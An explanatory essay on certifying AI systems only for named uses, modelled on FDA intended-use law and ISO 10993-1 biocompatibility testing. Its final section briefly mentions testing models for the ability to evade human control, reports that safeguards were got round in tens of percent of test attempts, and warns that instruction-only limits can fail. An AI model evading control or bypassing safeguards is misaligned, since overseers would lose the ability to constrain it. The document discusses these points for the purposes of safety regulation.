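# Certifying AI systems for named uses only, on the model of biocompatibility testing

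## What it means to approve a device or an AI system for one use

A polymer that is acceptable in a skin patch may be unacceptable in an arterial implant. The patch touches intact skin for a few days, while the implant sits in flowing blood for years, where the same material can provoke clots. Medical device standards therefore treat biocompatibility as a material's ability to perform with an appropriate response from the body in a specific application, rather than rating materials as safe in general. The main standard, ISO 10993-1, deals with finished devices and their contact with the body. Similarly, a chatbot that is acceptable for drafting letters, which a clerk reads before sending, may be unacceptable for advising nurses on drug doses, where a fluent wrong answer can injure a patient.

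Under context-bound certification, an authority would approve an AI system only for the uses named in the approval. The proposal borrows from medical device law, where the way a regulator treats a product often depends more on its intended use than on how it is built.

### Intended use

In the United States, a medical device is roughly an instrument, machine, implant or similar article whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. A product that achieves its main purpose by chemical action in the body is usually a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both, gives tongue depressors and programmable pacemakers as examples of devices in *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*.

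Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. A magnifying lens for stamp collectors is not a medical device, but the same lens may become one if the seller advertises it for diagnosing skin cancer. Under the federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations), intended use means "objective intent", which the authorities infer from labels, advertising, the firm's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. In practice, courts have decided the matter by promotional claims with very few exceptions, according to a commentary in The National Law Review. The FDA takes a broader view, and its staff tell manufacturers in training material that actual use, as well as labelling and promotion, can bring a product under device regulation.

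Software faces the same test, with some exclusions that Congress added in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), software for hospital administration, keeping patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device. Some software that advises health professionals is also excluded if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. In *Step 1* of its online guide to digital health policy, the FDA asks developers to apply the test separately to each function of a product. A clinic's letter-drafting tool most likely counts as administrative support, but a dosing tool may well be a device, depending on whom it advises and whether that person can check the basis for its advice.

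A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims for it has a good argument that it is not selling a medical device, even though some customers will ask about drug doses. But under the eCFR text, a firm's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can count as evidence of intent. The text makes an exception only when health care providers use a device in a new way and the FDA has already authorised that device or exempted it from review.

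### Indications, off-label use and foreseeable misuse

Device law distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose. The indications for use are narrower and cover the disease or condition that the device addresses and the patients it is for. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance on its most common route to market, illustrates the difference with metal plates for broken bones. One plate is for fractures in the shaft of a long bone and another is for fractures at the ends. Their indications differ, but both plates have the same intended use of fixing long bones.

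Some devices have indications that name no disease or patient. A scalpel may be indicated "for cutting tissue", and an imaging machine for taking pictures of the body. The FDA calls these "tool type" indications. Approval for a stated use can therefore still be very broad. An AI certificate for "answering questions" would also be tool-type and would restrict almost nothing.

Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose, patient or setting that its authorisation doesn't cover. US law generally leaves doctors free to do this but restricts what manufacturers may promote. Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker does not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour, such as a patient reusing a single-use needle. The two can overlap, but they call for different judgments. An off-label treatment may be good medicine that nobody has paid to have approved. A careful designer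 plans for foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital clerk asking about a dose in a letter-writing chatbot that is already open.

When the FDA allows a device onto the US market, it can attach limitations if it sees a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device for a purpose not on its proposed label, and that this could cause harm.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk, and most need no review before sale, though their makers must still register them and report injuries. Class II devices carry moderate risk. Class III devices sustain life, play a substantial role in preventing serious harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

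Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must show with valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, without relying on its similarity to another device. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, an application includes laboratory studies of toxicology, biocompatibility, wear and shelf life, as well as clinical investigations, with their protocols, complications, device failures, patient complaints and data on each individual subject.

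The second route, De Novo classification, is for devices with low or moderate risk and nothing comparable already on sale. The maker submits bench tests, clinical data where relevant, and an explanation of which regulatory controls would keep the risk acceptable. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* also requires that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. A successful request creates a new category of device, and later products can enter the market by comparison with the first one.

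*Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) uses Apple's heart-rhythm software for its watch as an example. Similar products were available only on prescription, and Apple wanted to sell directly to consumers. It therefore had no suitable product to compare its software with, so it went through De Novo. Five later products, three from Apple and one each from Samsung and Fitbit, used the easier 510(k) route.

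That easier route is called clearance, or 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The FDA first checks that the two have the same intended use. It then compares their materials, design, energy source and other features. If these differ significantly, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and that the differences raise no new kind of safety question. A laser for dissecting embryos, for instance, could not use a mechanical cutter as its predicate, because its heat might damage the embryo, a risk that reviewers of the cutter never had to consider.

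A new purpose can also rule out clearance by comparison with an earlier device. The FDA describes a surgical device that had been cleared for destroying heart tissue, which its maker then wanted to market for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology was similar, but the treatment requires a long maze of scars across the heart's upper chambers, which adds risks to the heart and its surroundings. Evidence that the device destroys tissue also does not prove that the patient gets better. The agency regarded this as a new intended use that needed premarket approval.

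Clearance is a comparison with an earlier device, and it often involves no clinical trial. In 2014 the FDA office that handles most devices was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions. In its 2023 draft guidance, *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions*, the agency still holds that laboratory and other non-clinical evidence is often enough, and that demanding more in those cases would conflict with its legal duty to use the least burdensome means. Aboy and colleagues report that about 99% of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has cleared or approved since 1976 came through 510(k). In recent years the agency has cleared an average of 2,929 devices a year, compared with 34 premarket approvals and 26 De Novo classifications.

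The published clinical record for AI devices is thin. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to results on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Their search relied on trial links in the FDA's public summaries, so it will have missed some trials. It also excluded the many accuracy tests on stored scans and records, which provide some evidence but don't show that patients do better.

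The FDA defends clearing new devices by comparison with a predicate on the grounds that it has already judged devices of that type to be reasonably safe. It argues in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that most of the technologies involved have long records of use without safety concerns, and that sending all of them through premarket approval would delay useful products and draw reviewers away from the riskiest devices. This argument is persuasive for a familiar device in a familiar use. It is weaker when the predicate itself entered the market by comparison, because a predicate need only be a lawfully sold device of the right class, and a chain of comparisons can run back to products sold before the modern law took effect in May 1976.

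The European Union and the United Kingdom require a conformity assessment instead of using the American system of clearance by predicate. In this assessment, the maker shows that the device meets legal requirements for its "intended purpose", their term for intended use. Both jurisdictions sort most devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices can declare conformity themselves. For higher classes, an independent organisation, called a "notified body" in the EU and an "approved body" in the UK, first examines the maker's quality system and technical documents. EU law also requires a clinical evaluation, which can sometimes use data from an equivalent device.

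### Models, systems and deployment contexts

In AI, a general-purpose model corresponds to the material and an AI system to the finished device. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and developers build it into many products. Many writers call such models foundation models, and the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that people can adapt them to health care tasks they weren't originally developed for. An AI system is the finished product that a person or organisation uses, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, interface and safeguards. The maker of the system is often not the maker of the model. Medical products that generate text or images frequently run on another company's model, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, and their makers may know little about what is inside it.

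A finished AI system behaves differently in different deployment contexts. A deployment context is the users, task, setting, permissions and oversight under which the system operates. Suppose a hospital uses one chatbot, with the same model and instructions, in two contexts. In the records office, it drafts letters that a clerk reads. On a night ward, it suggests doses to a nurse who has no pharmacist to ask. If the hospital then allows the chatbot to enter orders directly into the prescribing software, this is a third context, because the permissions and oversight have changed even though the task is still dosing.

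The proposal is to certify the finished AI system for named deployment contexts and to treat every other context as unapproved. The underlying model would get no certificate of its own. The FDA likewise states in its 510(k) guidance that it does not clear or approve materials. A company with a certificate for drafting letters under a clerk's review would need a separate one for dosing advice. "Unapproved" could mean that the law forbids a use outright, or that it leaves the decision to a responsible professional, as US law does with off-label treatment. The second rule is much looser, particularly where the user has no professional training.

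Part of the biomaterials rule carries over easily to AI. The FDA singles out certain changes as likely to create a new intended use, including moves from adults to children, from hospital to home, from diagnosis to screening, and from occasional to continuous monitoring. Each of these would matter for an AI system as well. But a device maker can usually say what its product is for, which is harder for the maker of a chatbot that accepts almost any request. According to Hall Render, the FDA lists "unclear intended-use boundaries" among the risks of generative AI. Regulators also have little experience with generative AI in devices. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and the Congressional Research Service could identify none that used it. The agency's discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asks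 for comments and sets no policy.

A device with a new intended use cannot be substantially equivalent to its predicate, but critics suspect that FDA reviewers stretch the term "intended use". The FDA attributed only about a tenth of its findings of non-equivalence to a new intended use, which could mean that the critics are right or that applicants choose their predicates well. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reviews complaints that loose and inconsistent readings of "intended use" and "indications for use" have let significantly altered devices through as equivalents of old ones. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of products for intensive care, covers 24 that the FDA cleared by comparison with a predicate. Most differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a new algorithm or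 an added source of data, but three had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

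## How biological evaluation ties a material to one use

Between about 1940 and 1980, the engineers who built the first long-term implants looked for materials that would do as little as possible in the body. Williams (2008), in *On the mechanisms of biocompatibility*, describes how they replaced carbon steels, which corroded, with stainless steel and later with cobalt–chromium and titanium alloys, and replaced nylon with more durable plastics such as polyethylene and silicone. The materials had to be non-toxic, non-irritant, non-carcinogenic and so on, and by default this list of negatives became the definition of biocompatibility. This definition treated biocompatibility as a property of the material alone, like density or melting point.

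### Williams's definition

David Williams, a biomaterials researcher, gives three reasons the field moved away from this view. The same material could provoke different responses at different sites in the body. Some uses needed a material that reacts with tissue, such as a coating that bonds to bone. Others needed a material that breaks down over time.

In 1986 specialists agreed on the present definition of biocompatibility, which Williams published the next year. A material now had to do a specific job while producing an appropriate "host response", meaning a response from the patient's body. The job determined which response was appropriate. For example, blood should clot under a dressing that stops bleeding but not in an artificial artery.

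Williams (2019) draws a stronger conclusion in *Specifications for Innovative, Enabling Biomaterials Based on the Principles of Biocompatibility Mechanisms*: if the response varies with the application, biocompatibility is a property of a material and its host together, and no material is "biocompatible" by itself. The patient's age, illnesses and medicines affect the result, as do the design of the device and the quality of the surgery. Williams complains that major journals, the FDA, other regulators and the most widely used device standards still refer to "biocompatible materials".

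The main standard is now largely consistent with the substance of his view. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published the sixth edition of ISO 10993-1 in November 2025. The definition in ISO's *Biological evaluation of medical devices* (2025) is almost the same as the 1986 one, except that it covers whole devices as well as materials. The introduction includes the warning that "Materials can be safe in one medical device and not in another".

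Williams acknowledges that the definition doesn't tell anyone how to test a material or design a better one. Among long-term implants, the same material also often suits several uses. In his 2008 review, Williams found that in the vast majority of cases a long-term implant material only had to do no harm, and that a short list of inert materials met this need. Titanium alloys, for example, are used in dental implants, hip stems, pacemaker cases and fracture plates. A material's good record in one use is therefore useful evidence, though not proof, that it will suit another.

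### The steps of an evaluation

ISO 10993-1 sets out a procedure for judging a device in its use. The manufacturer is responsible for carrying it out, and regulators or independent assessors then examine the documents.

The evaluator starts by describing the finished device, including its materials, shape, surface and manufacturing residues, and how it will touch the body. The description also covers the intended use, which for ISO typically includes the medical condition, patients, tissue, users and setting. A written plan records all of this. It also states in advance which biological risks would be acceptable, according to *New revision of important biocompatibility standard published* (2026) by NSAI, the Irish standards body.

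The evaluator then classifies the device by the tissue it touches and the duration of contact. The current edition has four groups for tissue:

- intact skin
- intact mucosal membranes, such as the lining of the mouth or urinary tract
- broken or damaged surfaces, and internal tissues other than blood
- circulating blood

Contact is limited if it lasts up to 24 hours, prolonged if it lasts more than 24 hours and up to 30 days, and long-term if it lasts more than 30 days. Contact can be indirect, as when fluid runs through a tube before it enters a vein. A device with no direct or indirect contact, such as stand-alone software (the FDA's example), needs no further biocompatibility evidence.

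For each group of tissues, a table lists the biological effects to assess for each duration of contact. These effects include cytotoxicity (damage to cells), sensitisation (allergy), irritation, systemic toxicity (harm elsewhere in the body), genotoxicity (damage to DNA), carcinogenicity, haemocompatibility (effects on blood, such as clotting) and local effects on the surrounding tissue. NAMSA's *ISO 10993-1:2025 Updates*, a guide by an American device-testing firm, stresses that the tables are not checklists. An evaluator who knows of another hazard in the device must assess that too.

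Assessing an effect doesn't always require a new test. The evaluator first collects existing data, such as published studies, earlier test results, clinical experience and information from suppliers. Chemical analysis can then show which substances come out of the device and in what amounts, and a toxicologist can judge whether those amounts are dangerous. The evaluator compares all this with the list of effects to find gaps. Tests on cells or animals come last and cover only what remains uncertain. ISO favours this order partly because it wants to reduce the use of animals.

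Finally, the evaluator estimates the remaining risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and compares it with the criteria in the plan. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must look first for a safer design, then for protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, and only then rely on warnings and training. It must repeat the analysis after any change to confirm that the change worked and introduced no new hazard. ISO thus treats a warning label as the weakest remedy, which is a problem for any scheme that would control a product mainly by stating its intended use.

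ISO sorts devices into twelve classes by four kinds of contact and three durations, so it doesn't have to list every use of silicone or steel. Because the classes describe exposure rather than medical purpose, a manufacturer can find the class for an entirely new kind of device. This works for devices because much of the biological harm depends on which tissue the device touches and for how long, and because toxicologists already have a list of likely harms. Uses of AI may be harder to classify.

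The classes are also coarse. NAMSA points out that two days and 28 days of contact both count as prolonged, although they may call for toxicity studies of different lengths. In the long-term class, a device that stays in place for 60 days should not have the same study as one that stays for ten years. The evaluator uses the class to identify which effects to consider, and the device's intended use to determine how to study them.

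### The finished-device rule

A material can change during manufacturing. A silicone part may keep traces of catalyst, pick up cleaning agents and pass through an oven before the manufacturer sterilises it with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. ISO therefore requires an evaluation of the finished device as people will use it, after packaging, storage and sterilisation. The chemicals to consider include leftover solvents, sterilising agents, impurities and breakdown products. A supplier's data on the raw polymer may cover few of these.

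The FDA likewise assesses the device in its final form. The 2020 edition of its guidance, *Use of International Standard ISO 10993-1*, gives the example of a manufacturer that adds an internal part that never touches the patient, but uses heat to join it to a part that does. The heat could alter the part that touches the patient, so the FDA recommends assessing that part again, even though the manufacturer did not mean to change it. By the same reasoning, a company that gave a certified chatbot a new search tool would need to recheck even answers that don't seem to involve searching.

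The rule allows some exceptions. Manufacturers may test a representative sample instead of the device, and the FDA offers model wording for documenting how the two compare. For dialysers, which clean blood through a membrane with a very large surface, the agency recommends testing components separately. It advises testing the complete dialyser only under conditions that draw out chemicals more rigorously than those in the standard.

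ISO has also made its rules on sterilisation residues more specific to the device. Until 2026, manufacturers took their limits for ethylene oxide from a table. Under the new edition of a companion standard, they must justify the limits for the particular device and its patients, according to *ISO 10993-7:2026 Introduces A Risk-Based Approach To EO Residual Limits*, a Med Device Online article by an adviser at a testing firm.

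### Device master files

The finished-device rule creates a problem for companies that buy their materials. A silicone supplier may refuse to reveal its full recipe to customers because they could pass it to a competitor, yet the FDA may need that recipe to judge the customer's device.

A device master file lets a supplier give the FDA information about a material without having to show it to customers. The confidential file contains the formulation, the manufacturing details and any toxicology data. The supplier then gives selected customers a letter that allows the agency to consult the file when it reviews their devices. An attachment to the FDA's biocompatibility guidance explains what to include.

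The FDA reviews a material supplier's file when a device maker cites it in an application, but it doesn't approve the file itself. The device maker still has to show that its own moulding, sterilisation and type of contact with the body don't undermine the supplier's evidence. The same data can therefore support many applications without making the material acceptable for every purpose. This arrangement might also suit firms that build on another company's AI model.

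### What changed in 2025

Earlier editions of ISO 10993-1 focused on intended use, which usually meant the use described in the device's instructions. NAMSA describes submissions in which the instructions stated a duration of use to get the regulator to agree on how much evidence was needed, even when people could feasibly use the device for longer. The 2025 edition adds reasonably foreseeable misuse to the evaluation and gives the example of using a device for longer than the manufacturer intended. If patients commonly wear a 20-day device for six weeks, the evaluator can no longer rely on the instructions to keep it out of the long-term class.

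The extent of this duty is unclear. The definition of foreseeable misuse, which ISO takes from its general risk management standard, ISO 14971, is broad enough to include misuse that nobody has yet observed. But the 2025 edition calls for evaluators to consider misuse when information such as complaints or clinical literature shows that it is systematic. NAMSA notes this tension. On the narrower reading, the maker of a new kind of device would have little misuse to consider, because nobody has had the chance to record any. TÜV NORD's *Revision of ISO 10993-1* (2025), an explanation by a German certification body, takes the middle position that evaluators need not consider every possible situation but must consider how typical or predictable misuse would change exposure.

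The method of counting exposure is stricter too. Any day on which a device touches tissue now counts as a full contact day, however short the contact. When at least 24 hours pass between uses, the evaluator adds up the contact days. When a patient uses the device every day, the evaluator counts calendar days from first use to last, including days with a replacement. A device that touches a patient for five minutes once a week for a year therefore has 52 contact days, which puts it in the longest class. Adding up the minutes would give four hours and 20 minutes, which would put it in the shortest. Contact of less than a minute still generally counts as negligible. If a device releases a chemical known to build up in the body, the evaluator must treat the contact as long-term or justify doing otherwise.

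ISO also removed two of the previous edition's contact categories, one for implants and one for "externally communicating" devices, which reach from outside the body to tissue or blood within it. Evaluators now classify both kinds of device by the tissue that each part touches.

The new rules on biological equivalence let a manufacturer rely on evidence from an earlier device or material. The manufacturer must show that the two are similar enough in chemistry, physical characteristics and manufacturing process, and that the new one brings no new or greater biological risk. Existing data must also show that the earlier one is biologically safe in a relevant type and duration of contact. Once equivalence is established, ISO prohibits further animal tests. These rules are stricter than 510(k) clearance in one respect, because a chain of 510(k) predicates need not lead back to safety data for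 the relevant kind of contact.

Manufacturers have to keep evaluating a device after it goes on sale, considering the significance of later changes and taking account of production and postmarket data. ISO doesn't require them to retest devices already on the market with an acceptable safety record. NAMSA still expects some retesting, because the new edition calls for genotoxicity evidence on devices that didn't previously need it, and many older products have none.

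On 25 May 2026, the FDA recognised parts of the 2025 edition, so manufacturers can cite those parts to meet some of the agency's requirements. NAMSA's *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025* identifies two exclusions, which the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) also reports. The agency does not accept the clause on estimating biological risk, which it considers inconsistent with ISO 14971. It also rejects the words "consumer products or" in a passage on low-risk devices for intact skin. Those words would let a history of safe use in consumer goods help to show that a material was low-risk. The FDA prefers its own list of common polymers and fabrics, which is close to a list of approved materials but can spare certain devices from testing only if they touch nothing except intact skin.

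The FDA made the change official in August 2026 in *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), a notice named after the law that lets it recognise standards. The new edition replaces the previous one on its list of recognised standards, with a transition period. The FDA's 2023 guidance remains in use, and its table of effects doesn't fully match ISO's. The committee responsible for the standard is preparing six guidance documents. According to NSAI, their subjects include misuse, equivalence, risk estimation and intermittent contact, so manufacturers will be working with some of the new rules before they have detailed advice on them.

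### One silicone in three devices

Suppose a company uses one grade of silicone in a skin electrode, a urinary catheter and a permanent implant under the skin. The table lists the main effects it would have to assess for each device under the 2025 edition.

| Device | Contact and duration | Main effects to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Skin electrode worn for a few hours | Intact skin, limited | Cytotoxicity, sensitisation, irritation |
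| Urinary catheter left in for a week | Intact mucosal membrane, prolonged | The same three, plus systemic toxicity and genotoxicity; local effects on tissue may also be relevant |
| Implant left under the skin for years | Internal tissue, long-term | All of the catheter's effects, including local effects on tissue, plus carcinogenicity |

The electrode has the shortest list. If a heart patient wears a fresh electrode every day for six weeks, the contact counts as long-term, but ISO still doesn't require genotoxicity or carcinogenicity evidence as long as the skin is intact. If nurses regularly put the electrode on burned or broken skin, it moves to a different contact group, where those effects can matter.

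The international and American tables differ on whether the catheter needs to be evaluated for genotoxicity. ISO now lists genotoxicity for prolonged contact with mucosal membranes, but the FDA's table does not. NAMSA suggests that a cautious manufacturer could combine the two tables and evaluate every effect listed in either. If the company used the same silicone tubing in a vein, also for a week, it would have to consider clotting and other effects on blood as well.

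For the implant, the company needs evidence that covers years, because the silicone may release substances slowly and the tissue around it may react long after the operation. Silicone also insulates pacemaker leads, which can run through a vein to the heart. For a lead placed this way, the evaluator would add effects on blood to the implant's list.

Some evidence can serve all three products. They share a starting material, so a toxicologist can use the supplier's chemical data for each one. Evidence from longer contact can also support shorter contact of a similar type. Using evidence from shorter contact to support longer contact is much harder, because testing a material on the skin for a few hours shows almost nothing about its effects after ten years under the skin.

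### How well the tests predict harm to patients

ISO advises caution about test results because cells and animals may react differently from patients. Patients also differ from one another, so some will react badly even to a well-established material.

Williams makes the more basic criticism that regulators and standards bodies have come to use toxicity as a surrogate for biocompatibility. In a typical cytotoxicity test, a technician soaks the material in salt solution or cottonseed oil at body temperature for 72 hours, then adds the resulting liquid to cells, usually for another 72 hours, and looks for damage. The test can detect toxic substances that escape quickly, such as leftover solvents or catalysts, but not anything that takes longer than three days to come out. According to Williams, most of the substances that escape quickly don't determine how a material behaves in patients.

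Williams gives metal-on-metal hip replacements as an example. Older replacements had a plastic socket, which shed particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Immune cells swallowed these particles and set off a process that dissolved nearby bone. Designers expected two hard metal surfaces to wear less and so cause less damage. But the metal particles were far smaller, often between 10 and 100 nanometres, and entered a different type of immune cell. Some patients had strong immune reactions, and their implants often failed quickly. Williams argues that the standard tests could not have revealed this, because they mainly examine substances that dissolve out of a material, while the damage came from particles that formed as the joint moved inside the patient.

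The tests can also leave a dispute unresolved after a device reaches patients. In the 1990s St. Jude Medical coated the sewing ring of an artificial heart valve with a thin layer of silver to prevent infection. The valve passed its safety tests, and surgeons implanted more than 35,000. After several deaths, critics blamed the silver for clots or slow healing, and the valve came off the market. By Williams's account, later studies found that patients with silver valves survived as long as those without, and a Canadian court found no proof that the silver had caused harm. Williams mainly argues that the original tests could not help either side because nobody understood well enough how the silver would interact with the surrounding tissue.

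Claims that silicone breast implants cause autoimmune disease raised a similar difficulty. Large population studies found no link, and the controversy appeared to subside. But Williams writes that manufacturers had no definitive answer when the claims returned, because there is still no valid laboratory test for whether a material can cause autoimmunity.

These cases show that a device can pass the tests while important questions about its safety remain open, but they don't show how often this happens. Williams chose them because they led to controversy, and he notes that millions of patients have done well with implants. Neither he nor the other main critic, the bioengineer Buddy Ratner, says how often devices that pass the tests go on to injure people. A low injury rate would be hard to credit to the tests, because manufacturers tend to choose materials that already have a long clinical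 record.

Ratner (2016), in *A pore way to heal and regenerate*, objects to calling an implant "biocompatible" when the body is isolating it as something foreign. Within a few weeks of an operation, the body usually encloses an implant in a capsule of scar tissue with few blood vessels. Under ISO's standards, the implant counts as biocompatible if the capsule is thin, between about 0.05 and 0.2 mm, and there is little other reaction after about 30 days. Ratner would call such materials "biotolerable" and keep "biocompatible" for materials that bring about normal healing and become part of the tissue.

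Ratner's evidence includes an experiment with a single polymer in two forms. Scar tissue walled off the solid form. Blood vessels grew into the porous form, which had connected pores about 0.04 millimetres wide, and there was little scarring. Ratner asks how both results can be "biocompatible" if the material and the application are the same. The finished-device rule partly resolves this, since a porous implant and a solid one are different devices and ISO counts physical structure as a possible hazard. The rule doesn't explain why both should get the same verdict.

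Whether a scar capsule matters also depends on the device. Patients may tolerate one around an implant that only has to fill a space. But a capsule can cut a biosensor off from the fluid it should measure, and scar tissue can block a drain that relieves pressure in the eye. Ratner suspects that such poor healing lies behind some of the more than 900,000 reports of device problems that the FDA received in 2015. He doesn't estimate how many, and the reports include problems unrelated to materials.

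## The argument for certifying AI by context, and the problem of listing uses

Williams holds that no material is biocompatible by itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

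### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look ordinary, such as a note telling an office worker that a project deadline is close and asking them to open a file. The harm lies in the file, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, including for people with honest reasons to send them.

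Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work better than lying. The essay cites research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, such as how to keep cells alive, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all questions about biological engineering.

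They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review all of a suspicious account's requests, which may number in the hundreds, instead of judging each one alone. Testers should still attack models, but mainly to learn early what criminals will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for dangerous uses that it can't prevent.

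The argument supports context-bound certification less than the essay's title suggests. Suppose an authority certifies a system for writing marketing emails. A criminal can use it for phishing without leaving the certified context, because the requests look the same. Specifying the context helps more when the people running the system can observe it, as when a hospital can see who uses its dosing tool and for which patients. But Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they leave aside over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they accept that studying the model makes sense. A nurse trusting a wrong dose from a chatbot is an example of over-reliance.

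Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law, that safety is sometimes a property of the model, meaning that changing the model can be the best way to make people safer. Other problems call for changes to the surrounding system or how people deploy it. O'Keefe objects to any blanket rule that excludes one kind of intervention.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They originally included nonconsensual intimate images of adults as well, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still consider it a worthwhile trade-off for developers to make a model refuse all nudity, because this inconveniences honest users much less than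 refusing to write emails would. On this reasoning, a developer may be right to change a model even when it lacks the context to distinguish good uses from bad ones.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) favors regulating uses by default and proposes a test for when the law should regulate models directly. The uses of a general-purpose model have so little in common that a rule covering all of them can refer only to technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These features are poor guides to harm, and companies can design around them. The paper compares such rules to the European Union's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique for altering DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry equal or greater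 risks.

They would accept rules on the technology itself only when rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their candidates for such rules include filters against intimate images of real people and controls on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A scheme that certified only uses would leave these hazards to other rules.

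### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same division as one between two professions. Safety engineers practise what the paper calls downstream safety, assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. Developers of general-purpose models mostly practise upstream safety, testing what a model can do, such as help make a weapon or evade human control, without reference to a particular use.

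The paper's example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it would touch frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force and take particular care over its control software. In the factory it would mainly endanger the workers who maintain it, so the key safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Tests of the robot alone would not show which safeguards it needed.

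Downstream analysis is the better method for accidents that depend on local detail. An engineer starts with a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate, and traces its possible causes. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, the engineer would ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. A developer who tested only the underlying model would have little reason to ask these questions.

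Upstream testing is better for dangers that don't depend on one customer's setting, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, and for finding faults that many products share. Shared faults can cause what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time. If a hospital, a bank and an airline build on one model, all three can fail on the same day even if each holds a valid certificate. McDermid and colleagues raise the possibility that the booking systems for every form of transport might fail together. They suggest that a national AI regulator should study such risks and advise the regulators of shipping, medicine and other fields, which lack both the legal powers and the staff to look beyond their own sectors.

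An example from the car industry suggests that it would be complex to assess a model once, upstream, and have every product maker rely on the result. Under ISO 26262, the carmakers' functional safety standard, engineers can analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the paper's authors advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the front wheels and the rear axle. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

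The two professions also expect very different levels of reliability. A safety engineer may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues note that in tests of AI models, people could get round the safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. They add that whether this rate is acceptable depends on the use, which upstream tests largely leave out.

### Translating the device standard

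The main parts of a biological evaluation have rough counterparts in AI:

| Biological evaluation | AI counterpart | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Material | General-purpose model | What can the model do, and how does it tend to fail? |
| Finished device | AI system | How does the model behave with this product's instructions, tools and safeguards? |
| Type of contact | Actions the system may take | Can it only give advice, or can it also change records and send orders? |
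| Duration of contact | Persistence and cumulative exposure | Does it keep memories, and how often do people rely on it? |
| Sterilisation | Fine-tuning and instructions | What did the product's maker change after receiving the model? |

The comparison between contact and permitted actions is perhaps the most useful. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends controlling "affordances", which are resources such as internet access or the ability to run code that let a system act on the world. An inspector can check these more easily than a model's general abilities. A regulator might use five levels of permission:

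- giving advice that a person checks
- giving advice that a person acts on directly
- reading private records
- taking actions that a person approves
- taking actions alone

The levels should depend on what the system can do, regardless of its instructions. *Emergence World* (2026), a study of AI agents operating together over long periods, warns that an instruction not to do something is only a soft constraint and can fail under pressure. ISO similarly prefers a safer design to a warning label. A hospital that doesn't want its chatbot to order drugs should not give it access to the prescribing software.

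Some proposals for robots already use similar ideas. Under *ARC* (2026), a compliance scheme for autonomous robots, evaluators would test the exact version of a model against scenarios for its intended "contact class" and environment. Passing would not be enough for approval, because tests of the model don't detect faulty sensors or problems that develop over a several-hour shift.

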